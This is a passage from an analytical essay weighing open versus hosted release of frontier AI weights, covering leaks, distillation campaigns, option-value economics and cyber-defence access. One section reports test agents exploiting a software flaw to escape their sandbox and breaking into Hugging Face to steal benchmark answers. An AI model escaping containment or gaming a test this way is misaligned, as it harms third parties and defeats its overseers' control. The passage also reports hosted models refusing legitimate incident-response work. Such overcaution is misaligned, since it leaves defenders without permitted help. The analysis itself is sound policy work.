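The best-documented losses of weights came through people with legitimate access. In early 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with researchers who applied for it, and by March somebody had posted the weights online. In January 2024 Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of the company's models. RAND counts at least one of these cases, and arguably both, as an irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time.

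Nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of a current frontier model's weights. In the autumn of 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt. Alper wrote in a Reuters report on his letters, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, that only a few cases of weight theft are known.

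In the closest recent incident, ai.rud.is reports, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in April 2026 to obtain an API key. For about two weeks, the key gave access to several models, including Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning of it and found that nobody had accessed weights. The breach came through a supplier, much as the earlier leaks came through a research programme and a customer.

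This short record is better evidence about public leaks than about secret theft. If someone had published the weights of a leading hosted model, the whole field would know, so the absence of such a case since 2024 suggests that public leaks are uncommon. A theft may stay hidden if the thief doesn't publish the weights. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most intruders of this kind go undiscovered for years. A state may therefore already hold a frontier model's weights without anyone outside it knowing.

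### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training a model on enough of a stronger model's answers, which can be done without a break-in. Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but Anthropic forbids competitors from distilling Claude and does not offer Claude commercially in China.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude in order to copy its capabilities (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In September the company said it had since found campaigns by seven Chinese developers, including a much larger one by Alibaba. The figures below are Anthropic's own.

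| Developer | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 | What the prompts mainly sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days | reasoning, grading of answers, replies to political questions that would pass censors |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million in May to July | reasoning, tool use, coding, computer vision |
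| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure | coding and tool use |
| Alibaba | not accused | over 151 million in May to July | written-out reasoning, software engineering |

The developers reached Claude through resellers that ran large networks of false accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed requests used for copying with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic moved to a second pool.

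Many of the prompts were designed to get more than finished answers. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a completed response and write it out step by step, which produces training data that shows how to solve a problem as well as the solution. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

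These figures do not measure how much of a competitor's ability came from Claude. A developer may discard many of the exchanges, each a question and its answer, or learn little from the rest. DeepSeek's share of the February total was under 1%, too little to account by itself for the quality of its models. The February account also did not report attempts to extract help with weapons.

The attributions also rest largely on evidence that only Anthropic holds, such as network addresses, request data and traffic timing, although industry partners corroborated some of the attributions. Lichtenberg (2026) reported the claims in Fortune as accusations. Anthropic had an interest in making them because it competes with these companies and cited the campaigns to support restricting chip exports to China.

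Others have since made similar claims. Just Security traces the suspicions back to 2024, when Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large volumes of data through OpenAI's API. On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI said in a joint warning, reported by MeriTalk, that six Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) from American models since at least late 2024. The six include Z.AI, which helped write the framework asking for stricter standards for open weights. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) went further, concluding in a joint report that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Together these claims make it likely that large-scale distillation happened, but they don't establish how much it contributed to China's progress. China rejects the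 claim that its developers have used distillation unfairly.

### How a distilled copy differs from stolen weights

Someone who steals the weights has the model itself, including any capability that testers missed. RAND's researchers point out that to run it, the thief needs only computing power and a description of its architecture, which the thief may be able to work out from the weights. The thief can then remove the safeguards and train the model further, as people do with published weights.

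A distilled copy is a different model, trained on the hosted model's answers. Its maker needs a base model and the means to train it. The copy tends to imitate the original best in the areas the prompts covered, and it cannot directly learn a dangerous capability that never appears in those answers.

A distilled model may acquire a dangerous capability indirectly. Anthropic reports that in its research, a model distilled from a frontier model became better at biological or cyber tasks even when the collected exchanges contained little about either subject. Anthropic attributes this to general reasoning carrying over from one field to another. Claude's safeguards do not carry over to a copy, which refuses only what its own maker trains it to refuse. A developer that publishes a distilled model could therefore pass on a danger that the original developer never found, and would need to run its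 own tests to find it.

Anthropic's defences against copying are incomplete. The company shows users summaries of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, and on Claude Fable 5 it also rewrites some of the text the model produces between steps of a task. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic tested these measures by training models on the altered transcripts. The models gained clearly less in coding and cybersecurity, but results in biology were mixed, and Anthropic called its defences against deliberate evasion "not yet highly robust".

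The methods used to build a model can also leak. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways others might obtain a company's methods, and notes that some can be learned from a brief conversation or a glance at a screen. A competitor with enough computing power could use them to build something similar, but that would take time and money, and the competitor still would not have the withheld model itself.

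### One thief or everyone

Defenders of the irreversibility argument reply that a thief who keeps the weights private is the only one who gains access to them, whereas publication gives everyone access. A state or company that steals a model to gain an advantage has good reason to keep it secret, because publishing it would give its competitors the same advantage and reveal the theft.

Some thieves want publicity. Extortion gangs threaten to release what they steal, and Anthropic's September disclosure describes one that posted a victim's data on a public website to force a payment. Whoever leaked LLaMA gave it away for free. But Anthropic designs its security to stop criminal gangs, among other attackers, and the states it cannot reliably keep out have the strongest reasons for secrecy. The worrying exception is a sophisticated insider, whom the protections do not cover and who might publish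 the weights out of conviction.

A thief who keeps the weights private can also do great harm. An actor able to steal from a well-defended company probably has the engineers and computing power to use the weights, and may be a government with military aims. The developer may never learn of the theft, in which case it can't warn anyone. Khanna's letters said that the theft of an advanced model by a hostile non-state actor could endanger all of humanity.

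Open release would also have given the thief the weights, so a secret theft can be worse only if the secrecy itself helps the thief, for example because possible victims do not know to prepare. This reply is weakest where a single powerful actor would cause most of the harm in either case. It is stronger when the danger comes from many people with modest resources, who could all download a model but could rarely steal one.

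The reply is much weaker in the case of distillation, because the accused companies have published the weights of many of their models. In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the government had evidence that Moonshot had improperly used American models to build its latest one. Shepard and Eastland, in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*, identify that model as Kimi K3, an open-weight release that competes with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. If Kratsios is right, some abilities of hosted American models are already available to everyone in another company's weights.

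### Adding the chance of escape to the example

In the invented example, a hosted model with a missed capability causes a loss of 20 if the provider keeps control of it. If there is a 10% chance that the model becomes as public as an open one, with a loss of 600, the expected loss rises to 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 600 = 78, and the tolerated probability falls from 30% to 7.7%. The expected loss would be the same if the provider kept control but failed to stop some users, so that a tenth of the later harm was certain to continue.

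If the thief instead keeps the weights private and causes a tenth of the harm that open release would, the expected loss is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 60 = 24. The tolerated probability is then 25%, close to its original value.

| | Loss if the capability is there, L | Tolerated probability, B/L |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted, no escape | 20 | 30% |
| Hosted, 10% chance of a private theft with a tenth of the harm | 24 | 25% |
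| Hosted, 10% chance of a private theft with half of the harm | 48 | 12.5% |
| Hosted, 10% chance that the model becomes public | 78 | 7.7% |
| Hosted, 10% chance that it becomes public, and a tenth of the harm continues if it does not | 130 | 4.6% |
| Open weights | 600 | 1% |

The fifth row combines this objection with the one about jailbreaks and undetected misuse, and the hosted standard is still more than four times looser than the open one. The chance of escape would have to be about 48% to lower the hosted figure to 2% by itself. The history of public leaks gives no reason to think that stolen weights reach the public nearly that often.

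Distillation could plausibly produce the 10%. A developer might estimate a 50% chance that a competitor will distil its model and publish the result, and a 20% chance that the copy will have the missed capability, which together give 10%. The loss would be somewhat below 78, because the competitor needs time to train a copy, leaving fewer than 60 months of exposure.

The calculation is less suitable for theft because it attributes the whole risk of escape to hosting, and intruders can also steal a model that a developer uses only internally. If there is a 10% chance, with or without hosting, of a theft that makes the weights public, keeping the model in-house already carries an expected loss of 60. Hosting it adds only 18, which corresponds to a tolerated probability of 33%, while publishing it adds 540, which corresponds to about 1.1%. The risk of theft that exists without hosting is a strong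 reason to secure a model and test it thoroughly as soon as it exists, but it hardly affects the choice between hosting and publishing. Only the extra risk that hosting creates, for instance by placing the weights in more data centres, counts against hosting.

A developer has more control over distillation than over stolen weights, because a competitor needs many of a model's answers to copy it. Anthropic found no attempts to distil its restricted models, Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, although it could have missed some. Restricting access lowers the chance of a public copy but also reduces the benefit of hosting, since fewer people can use the model.

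## Whether lasting benefits count the same as lasting harms

Another objection concerns premise 5, which includes the harm from releasing a dangerous model but not the benefits lost by holding back a safe one. Critics who raise it argue that the permanence of open release is often a good thing.

Open release has lasting benefits. The developer cannot take the model back from its users, so a hospital or laboratory with its own copy can keep using it after the developer raises prices, retires the model or goes out of business. What people learn with the model stays known, even if every copy later disappears. Delaying release can also permanently prevent benefits that depend on having the model by a certain date. The critics conclude that if permanent harms justify a stricter standard of evidence, permanent benefits should loosen it, and the two effects may cancel out.

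Whether lasting benefits count the same as lasting harms depends on why permanence matters. Permanence can make an effect larger, because a loss that lasts for decades is worse than one that ends next week. When size is the question, lasting benefits and harms count equally. Permanence can also take away later choices, and lasting benefits and harms differ in how they affect those. Sunstein's *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) discusses both ideas in environmental law, where officials often have to decide before they know the consequences.

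### Permanence as a matter of size

The rule B/L already counts lasting benefits in full. In the invented example, B is the total benefit over all 60 months. If the knowledge people gain with the model is worth another 6 units after the model is obsolete, B rises from 6 to 12 and the tolerated probability for open release rises from 1% to 2%. B would have to be 180, thirty times the original figure, to reach the 30% that applies to hosting.

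Harm can also outlast the model, and critics who extend the benefits past month 60 have to extend the harms too. Knowledge gained through a hosted model lasts as long as knowledge gained with open weights, so it gives no reason to prefer publication. Only the extra benefit of publishing counts, which is what people can do with their own copy but not through a provider. In the example, a missed capability causes a loss of 20 if the model is hosted and 600 if it is published. At a 1% chance of a missed capability, publishing adds 5.8 units of expected loss, so it is the better choice only if the extra benefit is larger than that, which is about as much as the hosted model provides in total.

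Some of the extra benefit comes from the commitment itself. Sunstein notes that people sometimes value giving up flexibility, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast. A developer that publishes weights can't withdraw them, so users can build on the model with less risk of losing access to it. They also don't have to depend on a provider that would then have power over them. But a developer can make this commitment at any time, and a year's delay reduces its value only if users need it sooner.

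Adding up benefits and harms in one unit is also difficult because, as Sunstein argues, some losses, such as the extinction of a species, are different in kind from a loss of money, though this does not make them infinitely valuable. He warns that such goods may be at stake on every side of a decision. Delayed research can cause this kind of loss too, because a patient who dies before researchers find a treatment is lost as permanently as a victim of misuse.

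### The value of keeping a choice open

The economics of irreversible choices began with decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to log a virgin redwood forest or keep it for recreation, when nobody yet knows how much people will value it. Keeping the forest leaves the option of logging it later, but logging it is effectively permanent. They concluded that the expected benefits of an irreversible decision should be reduced to reflect the options it closes off. Claude Henry reached the same conclusion that year.

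Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the argument with two periods. Let B₁ be the benefit in the first period and B₂ the benefit in the second, which depends on an unknown factor θ. The planner learns θ at the start of the second period. The total expected value is then

- B₁(log) + E[B₂(log, θ)] if the planner logs the forest now;
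- B₁(keep) + E[max{B₂(keep, θ), B₂(log, θ)}] if the planner keeps it and decides again later.

E is the average over the possible values of θ. A planner who ignored the chance to learn would replace the last term with max{E[B₂(keep, θ)], E[B₂(log, θ)]}, the value of the plan that looks best on average today. The difference between the two terms is the option value. It is never negative, because a planner who chooses after learning θ can always do at least as well as one who chooses beforehand. It doesn't depend on risk aversion.

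Publishing weights corresponds to logging the forest. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the model has a missed capability, and three months of testing would reveal for certain whether it does. A developer who expected to learn nothing would never publish, because the expected loss is larger than the benefit, and would end up with 0. A developer who expected to learn the answer would test first, then publish in 98% of cases and receive the remaining 57 months of benefits, worth 5.7 units. The average is about 5.6 units, which is the option value.

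Fisher stresses that the option to postpone has value only because the decision-maker learns something by waiting. A developer that holds back a model for three months without studying it gives up three months of benefits and learns nothing. If Barnett and Thiergart are right that tests cannot put an upper limit on a model's abilities, the gain from waiting is smaller than it would be with perfect tests, though better methods could still lower the chance of missing an ability.

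Another assumption fits AI less well. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that Arrow and Fisher assumed independent learning, meaning that information arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land. Some information about an AI model arrives only after release, when thousands of people try things the testers did not think of. Critics can fairly say that a developer who waits in private will never learn these things. But discoveries made after publication come too late to change the decision to publish, although they can help with defences and with the next model. A staged release that begins with hosting provides some of the same information while the developer can still act on it. In the example, hosting for the three months of testing brings 0.3 units of benefit and, at a 2% chance of a missed capability, 0.4 units of expected loss, so the developer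 learns from real users at an expected net loss of about 0.1 units.

Economists have also disputed how far the result extends beyond simple cases. According to Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, the 1974 papers established that delay can be best even when waiting has a cost, provided the choice is all-or-nothing or benefits rise linearly. Later economists found cases where the prospect of learning more did not favour caution, mostly where the decision-maker could choose how much to invest. Narain and colleagues reply that these exceptions are rare and probably unimportant in practice. The decision to publish a given set of weights is all-or-nothing, so it falls within the undisputed part of the theory. Decisions about how large a model to publish, or how much hazardous material to filter out of its training data, are matters of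 degree and fall outside the undisputed part.

### When waiting also closes off choices

Environmental economists later found that both sides of a decision can be irreversible. Kolstad (1996) describes this problem for climate policy in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*. A government unsure how bad warming will be may want to cut emissions now, because the gases will stay in the air. It may also want to delay building pollution controls, because the money would be wasted if the danger turned out to be small. Sims and Finnoff (2014) write in *Opposing Irreversibilities in Environmental Policy* that when both kinds of irreversibility are present, an environmental threshold and an economic threshold guide policy.

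Irreversible environmental damage is a reason to act early and unrecoverable control costs are a reason to wait, so the right timing can be unclear. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, reports Kolstad's finding that faster learning favours lower emissions at first if controls can be undone without loss, but that the effect is ambiguous if part of their cost is unrecoverable. Saphores and Carr found that the direction depends on the amount of uncertainty, and that immediate cuts become best once it is large enough. The economist Sims writes that unrecoverable costs often have a larger effect than irreversible environmental damage. Critics of the irreversibility argument can therefore cite economic research for the view that uncertainty doesn't always favour caution.

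Pindyck's model also shows how much uncertainty should delay action. In it, the damage done by each unit of pollution drifts unpredictably from year to year, and a government can stop the pollution by paying a cost it can never recover. With no uncertainty, the government should act when the damage it would prevent equals the cost. With uncertainty, it should wait until that damage is γ/(γ − 1) times the cost, where γ depends on the interest rate and on how much the damage fluctuates. If the interest rate is 4% and the damage has no overall trend and a yearly volatility of 20%, γ is 2 and the government should wait until the damage is twice the cost. At 40% volatility, the factor is about 3.7.

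A developer cannot undo publication, so by similar reasoning it should publish a model only when the benefits exceed the expected loss by a clear margin. This margin grows with uncertainty but is finite, so a developer following the rule would eventually publish a model that kept passing better tests, even though some doubt remained.

The conflict is less balanced for AI models than for the climate. A government cannot recover the money it spends on cleaner power stations, nor quickly remove the gases it allows into the air. A developer that withholds weights commits itself to much less, because it can publish them the following week. Sunstein describes a sense in which even the lost week of benefits is irreversible, because lost time cannot be recovered. His example is an Alaskan oil project delayed by five years. The oil is still in the ground, but people lose the use of it for those years.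 He considers this sense too weak to be useful, because it applies to every decision.

A postponed benefit does not cancel a harm that nobody can stop, because a developer can still obtain most of the benefit after a delay but can't prevent further harm after publishing a dangerous model. The objection that lasting benefits count the same as lasting harms is stronger where waiting destroys the benefit. A model that could help doctors during an epidemic may be of little use afterward, and a research group may break up if it cannot get the tools it needs. Knowledge that lets other people make further discoveries may also be worth more the earlier it arrives. Sunstein accepts that waiting to learn makes sense only if little is lost in the meantime.

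### Three more months of testing

The example can show how much would have to be lost. Suppose testers have found no dangerous capability but put the chance that they missed one at 2%. Three more months of testing would halve the chance of publishing a model with such a capability, to 1%, because if the model had one, the testers would find it half the time and the developer would then not publish.

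If the developer publishes now, the expected loss is 2% of 600 units, or 12. If it waits three months, the model has 57 months of use left, so the expected loss is 1% of 570, or 5.7. Waiting reduces the expected loss by 6.3 units and forgoes 0.3 units of benefits, a net gain of 6.0. It is the better choice unless the delay also destroys more than 6.0 units of lasting value, which is as much as the model yields in its entire 60 months.

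The developer could repeat the exercise. The table assumes that each additional three months of testing halves the remaining chance of a missed capability. It leaves out the benefit, always below 0.1 units, that the developer gives up in the rare cases when testers find the capability.

| Months of testing before publication | Chance of a missed capability | Remaining benefit | Expected loss | Net value |
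|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 6.0 | 12.0 | −6.0 |
| 3 | 1% | 5.7 | 5.7 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.5% | 5.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 9 | 0.25% | 5.1 | 1.3 | 3.8 |
| 12 | 0.125% | 4.8 | 0.6 | 4.2 |
| 15 | 0.06% | 4.5 | 0.3 | 4.2 |
| 18 | 0.03% | 4.2 | 0.1 | 4.1 |

The developer does best to publish after 12 to 15 months. After that, another round of tests loses more in benefits than it prevents in expected harm. The assumption of steady halving is optimistic, since new methods become harder to find. If testing could not get below 1%, the developer would gain nothing by waiting longer than three months, and would have no reason to publish unless the benefits were larger than assumed.

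Being able to learn more before release also tightens the standard for a model that already meets it. At a 0.8% chance of a missed capability, the developer passes the 1% test and can expect to gain 1.2 units by publishing at once. If it could halve that chance in three months, its expected gain from waiting would be 3.4 units. Immediate publication would then be best only if the chance were already below about 0.1%, a threshold ten times stricter than under the rule that treats release as a choice between now and never. If the three months cut the 0.8% chance by only a twentieth, waiting would add less than 0.2 units, and the two rules would nearly agree.

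Critics can push the threshold for immediate publication back up by showing that delay does permanent damage. If waiting three months would destroy 3 units of lasting value, the developer should publish at once when the chance of a missed capability is below about 1%. If it would destroy 6 units, the threshold is 2%. These are large losses for a short delay, since benefits spread evenly over 60 months would lose only a twentieth of their value. At a 2% chance of a missed capability, such benefits would have to total 126 units instead of 6 before publishing now was as good as waiting. Critics therefore need to show either that the benefits are very large or that much of their value depends on the next few months.

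### What researchers need open weights for

Scientific research is a good test case because researchers use weights in ways that hosted models do not allow, and their findings can last indefinitely. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) identify three obstacles to drawing scientific conclusions from experiments on hosted models that return only text.

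Research on a closed model can be hard to repeat because the model may change. Between March and June 2023, the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a test of recognising prime numbers shifted by up to 60%. Providers do not always announce such changes, and they eventually retire old versions. Both versions of GPT-3.5 in that comparison are now unavailable, so nobody can repeat the experiment. With open weights, a researcher can keep a fixed copy and give it to anyone who wants to check the result.

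Researchers also cannot tell what produced an answer. A hosted product may combine a language model with hidden instructions, filters, web search and other tools. If one product does better than another, the reason may be an attached calculator, and the customer cannot separate its effect from the model's. Finally, users of hosted products cannot see some of the information they need. A doctor using a model for diagnosis would want to know how confident it is, and most methods for estimating this need the probabilities the model assigns to its possible answers. Asking the model to state its confidence is a poor replacement, because it has no direct access to those probabilities.

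Michaelov and colleagues do not conclude that scientists always need open weights. Their judgements vary with the aim of the research.

| Aim of the research | Hosted model | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Showing that some model can do a task | Enough | Enough |
| Producing solutions that others can verify | Enough | Enough |
| Measuring what a model does | Only if the provider keeps the version fixed | Enough |
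| Comparing models | Only if researchers can also separate the model from the software around it | Enough |
| Explaining behaviour from a model's answers | Only if the provider also supplies the missing information | Enough |
| Explaining behaviour from a model's internal workings | Not possible | Sometimes; may need training data or code |

In *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026) give similar advice for a field where researchers often need to repeat one another's work. They recommend starting with small, open models and checking the results of the whole procedure. They add that researchers who run a model themselves have more control over where their data goes, which matters when the data is confidential.

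It is harder to say how much research depends on open weights. Michaelov and colleagues cite surveys showing that scientists commonly use closed models, and in many cases increasingly so. Stoltz and colleagues found little use of language models of any kind in published sociology so far. Such counts don't show which tools researchers could not do without. The popularity of closed models suggests that many scientists accept their drawbacks, although some may be drawing conclusions that nobody will be able to check.

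The argument for small, open models also weakens the case for publishing the most capable ones early. Of the 23 model families that Stoltz and colleagues list, 21 include models with open weights, so a sociologist who needs a fixed model to classify interviews has plenty to choose from. Most of these models are probably far from any dangerous threshold. Withholding a new frontier model for a few months mainly affects people who study frontier models. Their loss is often temporary, because others can repeat earlier experiments if the developer publishes the weights later, for instance when it retires the model. The loss is permanent if the developer deletes the weights or never publishes them.

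### Safety research with a deadline

The case for urgency is stronger for AI safety research. Researchers outside the companies may need to retrain a model freely, study a version that doesn't refuse requests, or examine its activations (the numbers it computes internally as it works), and published weights allow all three. People who fear that humans could lose control of much more capable systems can argue that this research has to be done before those systems exist. On that view, it may be worth publishing a model that some people will use to kill, because the research could reduce a far greater danger later. Publication might also make the public and governments more aware of what AI can do.

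In the example, a safety benefit of this kind could exceed 6.0 units. If losing control of later systems would do 10,000 units of harm, three months of earlier research would have to lower its probability by more than 0.06 percentage points. Even that small reduction is a lot to expect from releasing one model three months sooner, when researchers already have many other open models. Publication can also undermine safety, because outsiders can use the same weights to make AI more capable. If a model could greatly speed up AI research, or copy itself and keep running without human help, publishing it might create the danger that the safety research was meant to prevent.

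The argument is therefore most persuasive for models that are useful for safety research and have limited power to do this sort of damage. People who expect companies and governments to manage later risks well have less reason to accept deaths now for the sake of outside research. The argument is also weaker if researchers can get adequate access without open release.

### Access for vetted researchers

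A developer can give such access by letting chosen researchers use a model while withholding its weights. This could remove most of the obstacles to science on hosted models. The developer could keep old versions available, let researchers run the language model without the surrounding software, and show them its output probabilities and internal activations. At least part of this is possible, since OpenAI hosted the original GPT-3 as a plain language model, as Michaelov and colleagues note. Researchers with this access could learn much of what open weights would reveal, and the developer could still end the access if it discovered a danger.

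The access available in 2026 falls well short of this. Michaelov and colleagues knew of no provider that let users choose an exact version, promised to keep it available for a reasonable period and gave assurances on both points. They also found no reliable way for customers to separate a hosted model from the system around it. Developers do give outsiders access for narrower purposes, as OpenAI did with SecureBio and Anthropic with its Mythos 5 partners. These arrangements help a developer check a model or protect against it, but they don't give independent scientists a stable model to study.

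Some of the gap would remain even if providers did more. The developer decides who gets access and may not welcome research that could embarrass it. Scientists who want to check a colleague's result also need access, perhaps years later, when the company has little interest in maintaining an old model. Vetting is also likely to favour established institutions. Sunstein warns that the burden of keeping an option open may fall on those least able to bear it, as it would on a small university without connections to an AI company.

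Giving researchers access on the provider's servers is also safer than sending them a copy, which someone may leak, as happened with Meta's LLaMA. Researchers who need to change a model can do so on those servers if the provider allows it.

Even partial access for researchers can make waiting better than immediate publication. Suppose a three-month delay would destroy 8 units of lasting research value, enough to make immediate publication better by 2 units. If vetted access preserved half of that value, the delay would destroy only 4 units, and waiting would be better by 2. A developer that wants time for more tests can therefore strengthen its case by giving researchers access in the meantime.

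## What defenders gain from open weights and lose by waiting

Waiting does the most harm when a benefit depends on acting first. Computer security is the clearest example, because attackers and defenders search the same software for the same flaws. If defenders find a flaw first, the software's maker can issue a patch, and the flaw stays fixed on every machine that installs it, even if much better models appear later. If attackers find it first, they may do their damage before a patch exists. Critics of the irreversibility argument conclude that a developer who holds back weights for further testing leaves flaws in place that defenders could have fixed.

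They add that defenders need models about as capable as attackers' models, as the industry's open letter of July 2026 also argued. Clément Delangue, co-founder of Hugging Face, a website where developers share open models, wants powerful models for "all defenders (not just a few selected ones)". In CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*, Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London argues that restricting legitimate defenders puts them at a disadvantage while attackers still have capable models.

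The skill that finds flaws for defenders is largely the skill that testers look for when they check whether a model could help attackers. If a model lacks this skill, publishing its weights will produce few new patches. If it has the skill and testers missed it, attackers and defenders get it at the same time. Under the rule B/L, most of the value of patching is therefore a smaller loss L rather than a larger benefit B. Other defensive work, such as sorting alerts or reading the records of an attack, takes less dangerous skills and counts toward B. The best-known case of open weights helping a defender involved this other kind of work.

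### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype as agents, which use tools and choose their own steps over a long task. To find the limits of their ability, OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse and had switched off the classifiers that guard its public products. The agents worked in an isolated environment and could reach the outside world only through Artifactory, a program that fetched software packages for them.

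The agents got onto the internet by exploiting a flaw in Artifactory that its maker did not know about. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold the benchmark's solutions and broke in to get them. They were trying to score well on the test, and OpenAI found no sign of a wider aim. OpenAI's later technical report dates the agents' escape to 8 July and the compromise of Hugging Face's systems to 11–13 July. Most of the activity came from the prototype, which OpenAI had never intended to release.

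Hugging Face published its own account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. The intruder had uploaded a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the software that processes datasets. The intruder then collected passwords and keys and moved into several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses a language model to pick out real threats among routine alerts, flagged the intrusion. The company closed the entry point, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It found no evidence of tampering with its public models. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own side only on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and said so publicly on 21 July.

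Hugging Face used AI agents to analyze the intruder's log of more than 17,000 recorded events. Its staff first tried leading commercial models through APIs, but their requests contained large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code. The providers' safeguards blocked them because they could not tell someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.AI had released the month before, on their own machines. They used it to rebuild the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. They reported finishing in hours what would usually take days. Because the model ran in-house, neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials had to leave the company.

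The disclosure of 16 July did not name the commercial models, but Hugging Face identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable in a longer account on 27 July, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). Fable's refusals were one drawback of the margin for error that Anthropic had built into its classifiers.

### How much the case supports

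The episode is good evidence that safeguards on hosted models can hinder a defender during an emergency. Hugging Face advised others to have a capable model vetted and ready to run on their own machines before an attack. SANS, an organisation that trains security staff, now teaches the same thing and points out that a procedure for requesting exceptions does not replace a model that responders have already tested.

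It is weaker evidence of how much the open weights contributed. Nobody gave the same log to a hosted model without the blocks, or to a second team working without AI, so the comparison of hours with days rests on Hugging Face's sense of how long such work usually takes. The company had already detected the intrusion before it turned to GLM-5.2. The model helped establish the damage, which is useful for cleaning up, but Hugging Face did not go as far as CNA's headline about the model's role in "stopping" the agent. Hugging Face's restraint is more telling because it has a commercial interest in open models, yet it wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

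The Hugging Face case does not support the claim that defenders need models as capable as the attacker's. GLM-5.2 was almost certainly less capable than the prototype that carried out most of the attack. Hugging Face needed a model that would not refuse the work, and one somewhat behind the best was good enough for reading a log. A stricter standard for open weights would not necessarily have prevented the release of GLM-5.2, since the framework that Z.AI helped to write applies that standard in full only to models more capable than the best hosted ones.

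The main intruder was a prototype that OpenAI had neither released as open weights nor offered to customers, so no rule about publishing weights would have affected it. Critics can cite this as evidence that defenders may be attacked by a model nobody outside its developer has seen, and so cannot wait for its public release to prepare. But OpenAI was able to respond by deactivating the prototype, encrypting it and cutting off its own researchers' access only because it had kept the weights.

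OpenAI also admitted Hugging Face to its programme for trusted security teams, which would have been more useful two weeks earlier. Such access can remove the refusals, but it does not let a company keep stolen credentials and attack data on its own machines, as GLM-5.2 did.

### Early access to withheld models

The large developers have looked for a middle course between publishing their best cyber models and withholding them. Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, giving about 50 organisations access to the withheld Claude Mythos Preview so they could search their own software for flaws. After a month, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that these partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it found two versions earlier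 with a weaker Claude model. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious.

Anthropic itself also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of them maintained by volunteers. Security firms checked 1,752 findings the model had rated high or critical and found that about 91% were real flaws, but only 62% were that severe. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. It expected many more patches soon, since it was still early in the 90 days maintainers customarily get before a flaw becomes public.

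Few of those patches arrived. On 2 November Anthropic (2026) counted 5,087 disclosed flaws of all severities across 680 projects and knew that 629 had been patched, about one in eight. The true share is probably higher, because some of the disclosures were recent and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, gives a less favourable count. It found 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, only 15 of them added since September, while Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings in the same period. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities.

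These counts cover open-source software and probably understate what the programme achieved, because partners that own their code can fix it without asking anyone. *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (The Hacker News, October 2026) reported that at least 129,000 flaws had been verified under Glasswing. Outsiders have no comparable count of how many the partners fixed. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier objected early on that Anthropic had published too little detail for anyone to check its claims.

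OpenAI's scheme is broader and puts more weight on repair. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme had verified thousands of individual professionals and hundreds of teams by May, according to Quartz (2026). Under the name Daybreak, the company combines this access with a tool that scans code and drafts patches. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports that by June human reviewers had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed, and the system had automatically judged over 500,000 more to be fixed. Either total may include minor faults. OpenAI also pays security researchers to work with more than 30 open-source projects and check each flaw and patch before the maintainers see it. The first five-day sprint raised hundreds of issues, and the projects accepted dozens of the resulting patches.

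### Who is left out

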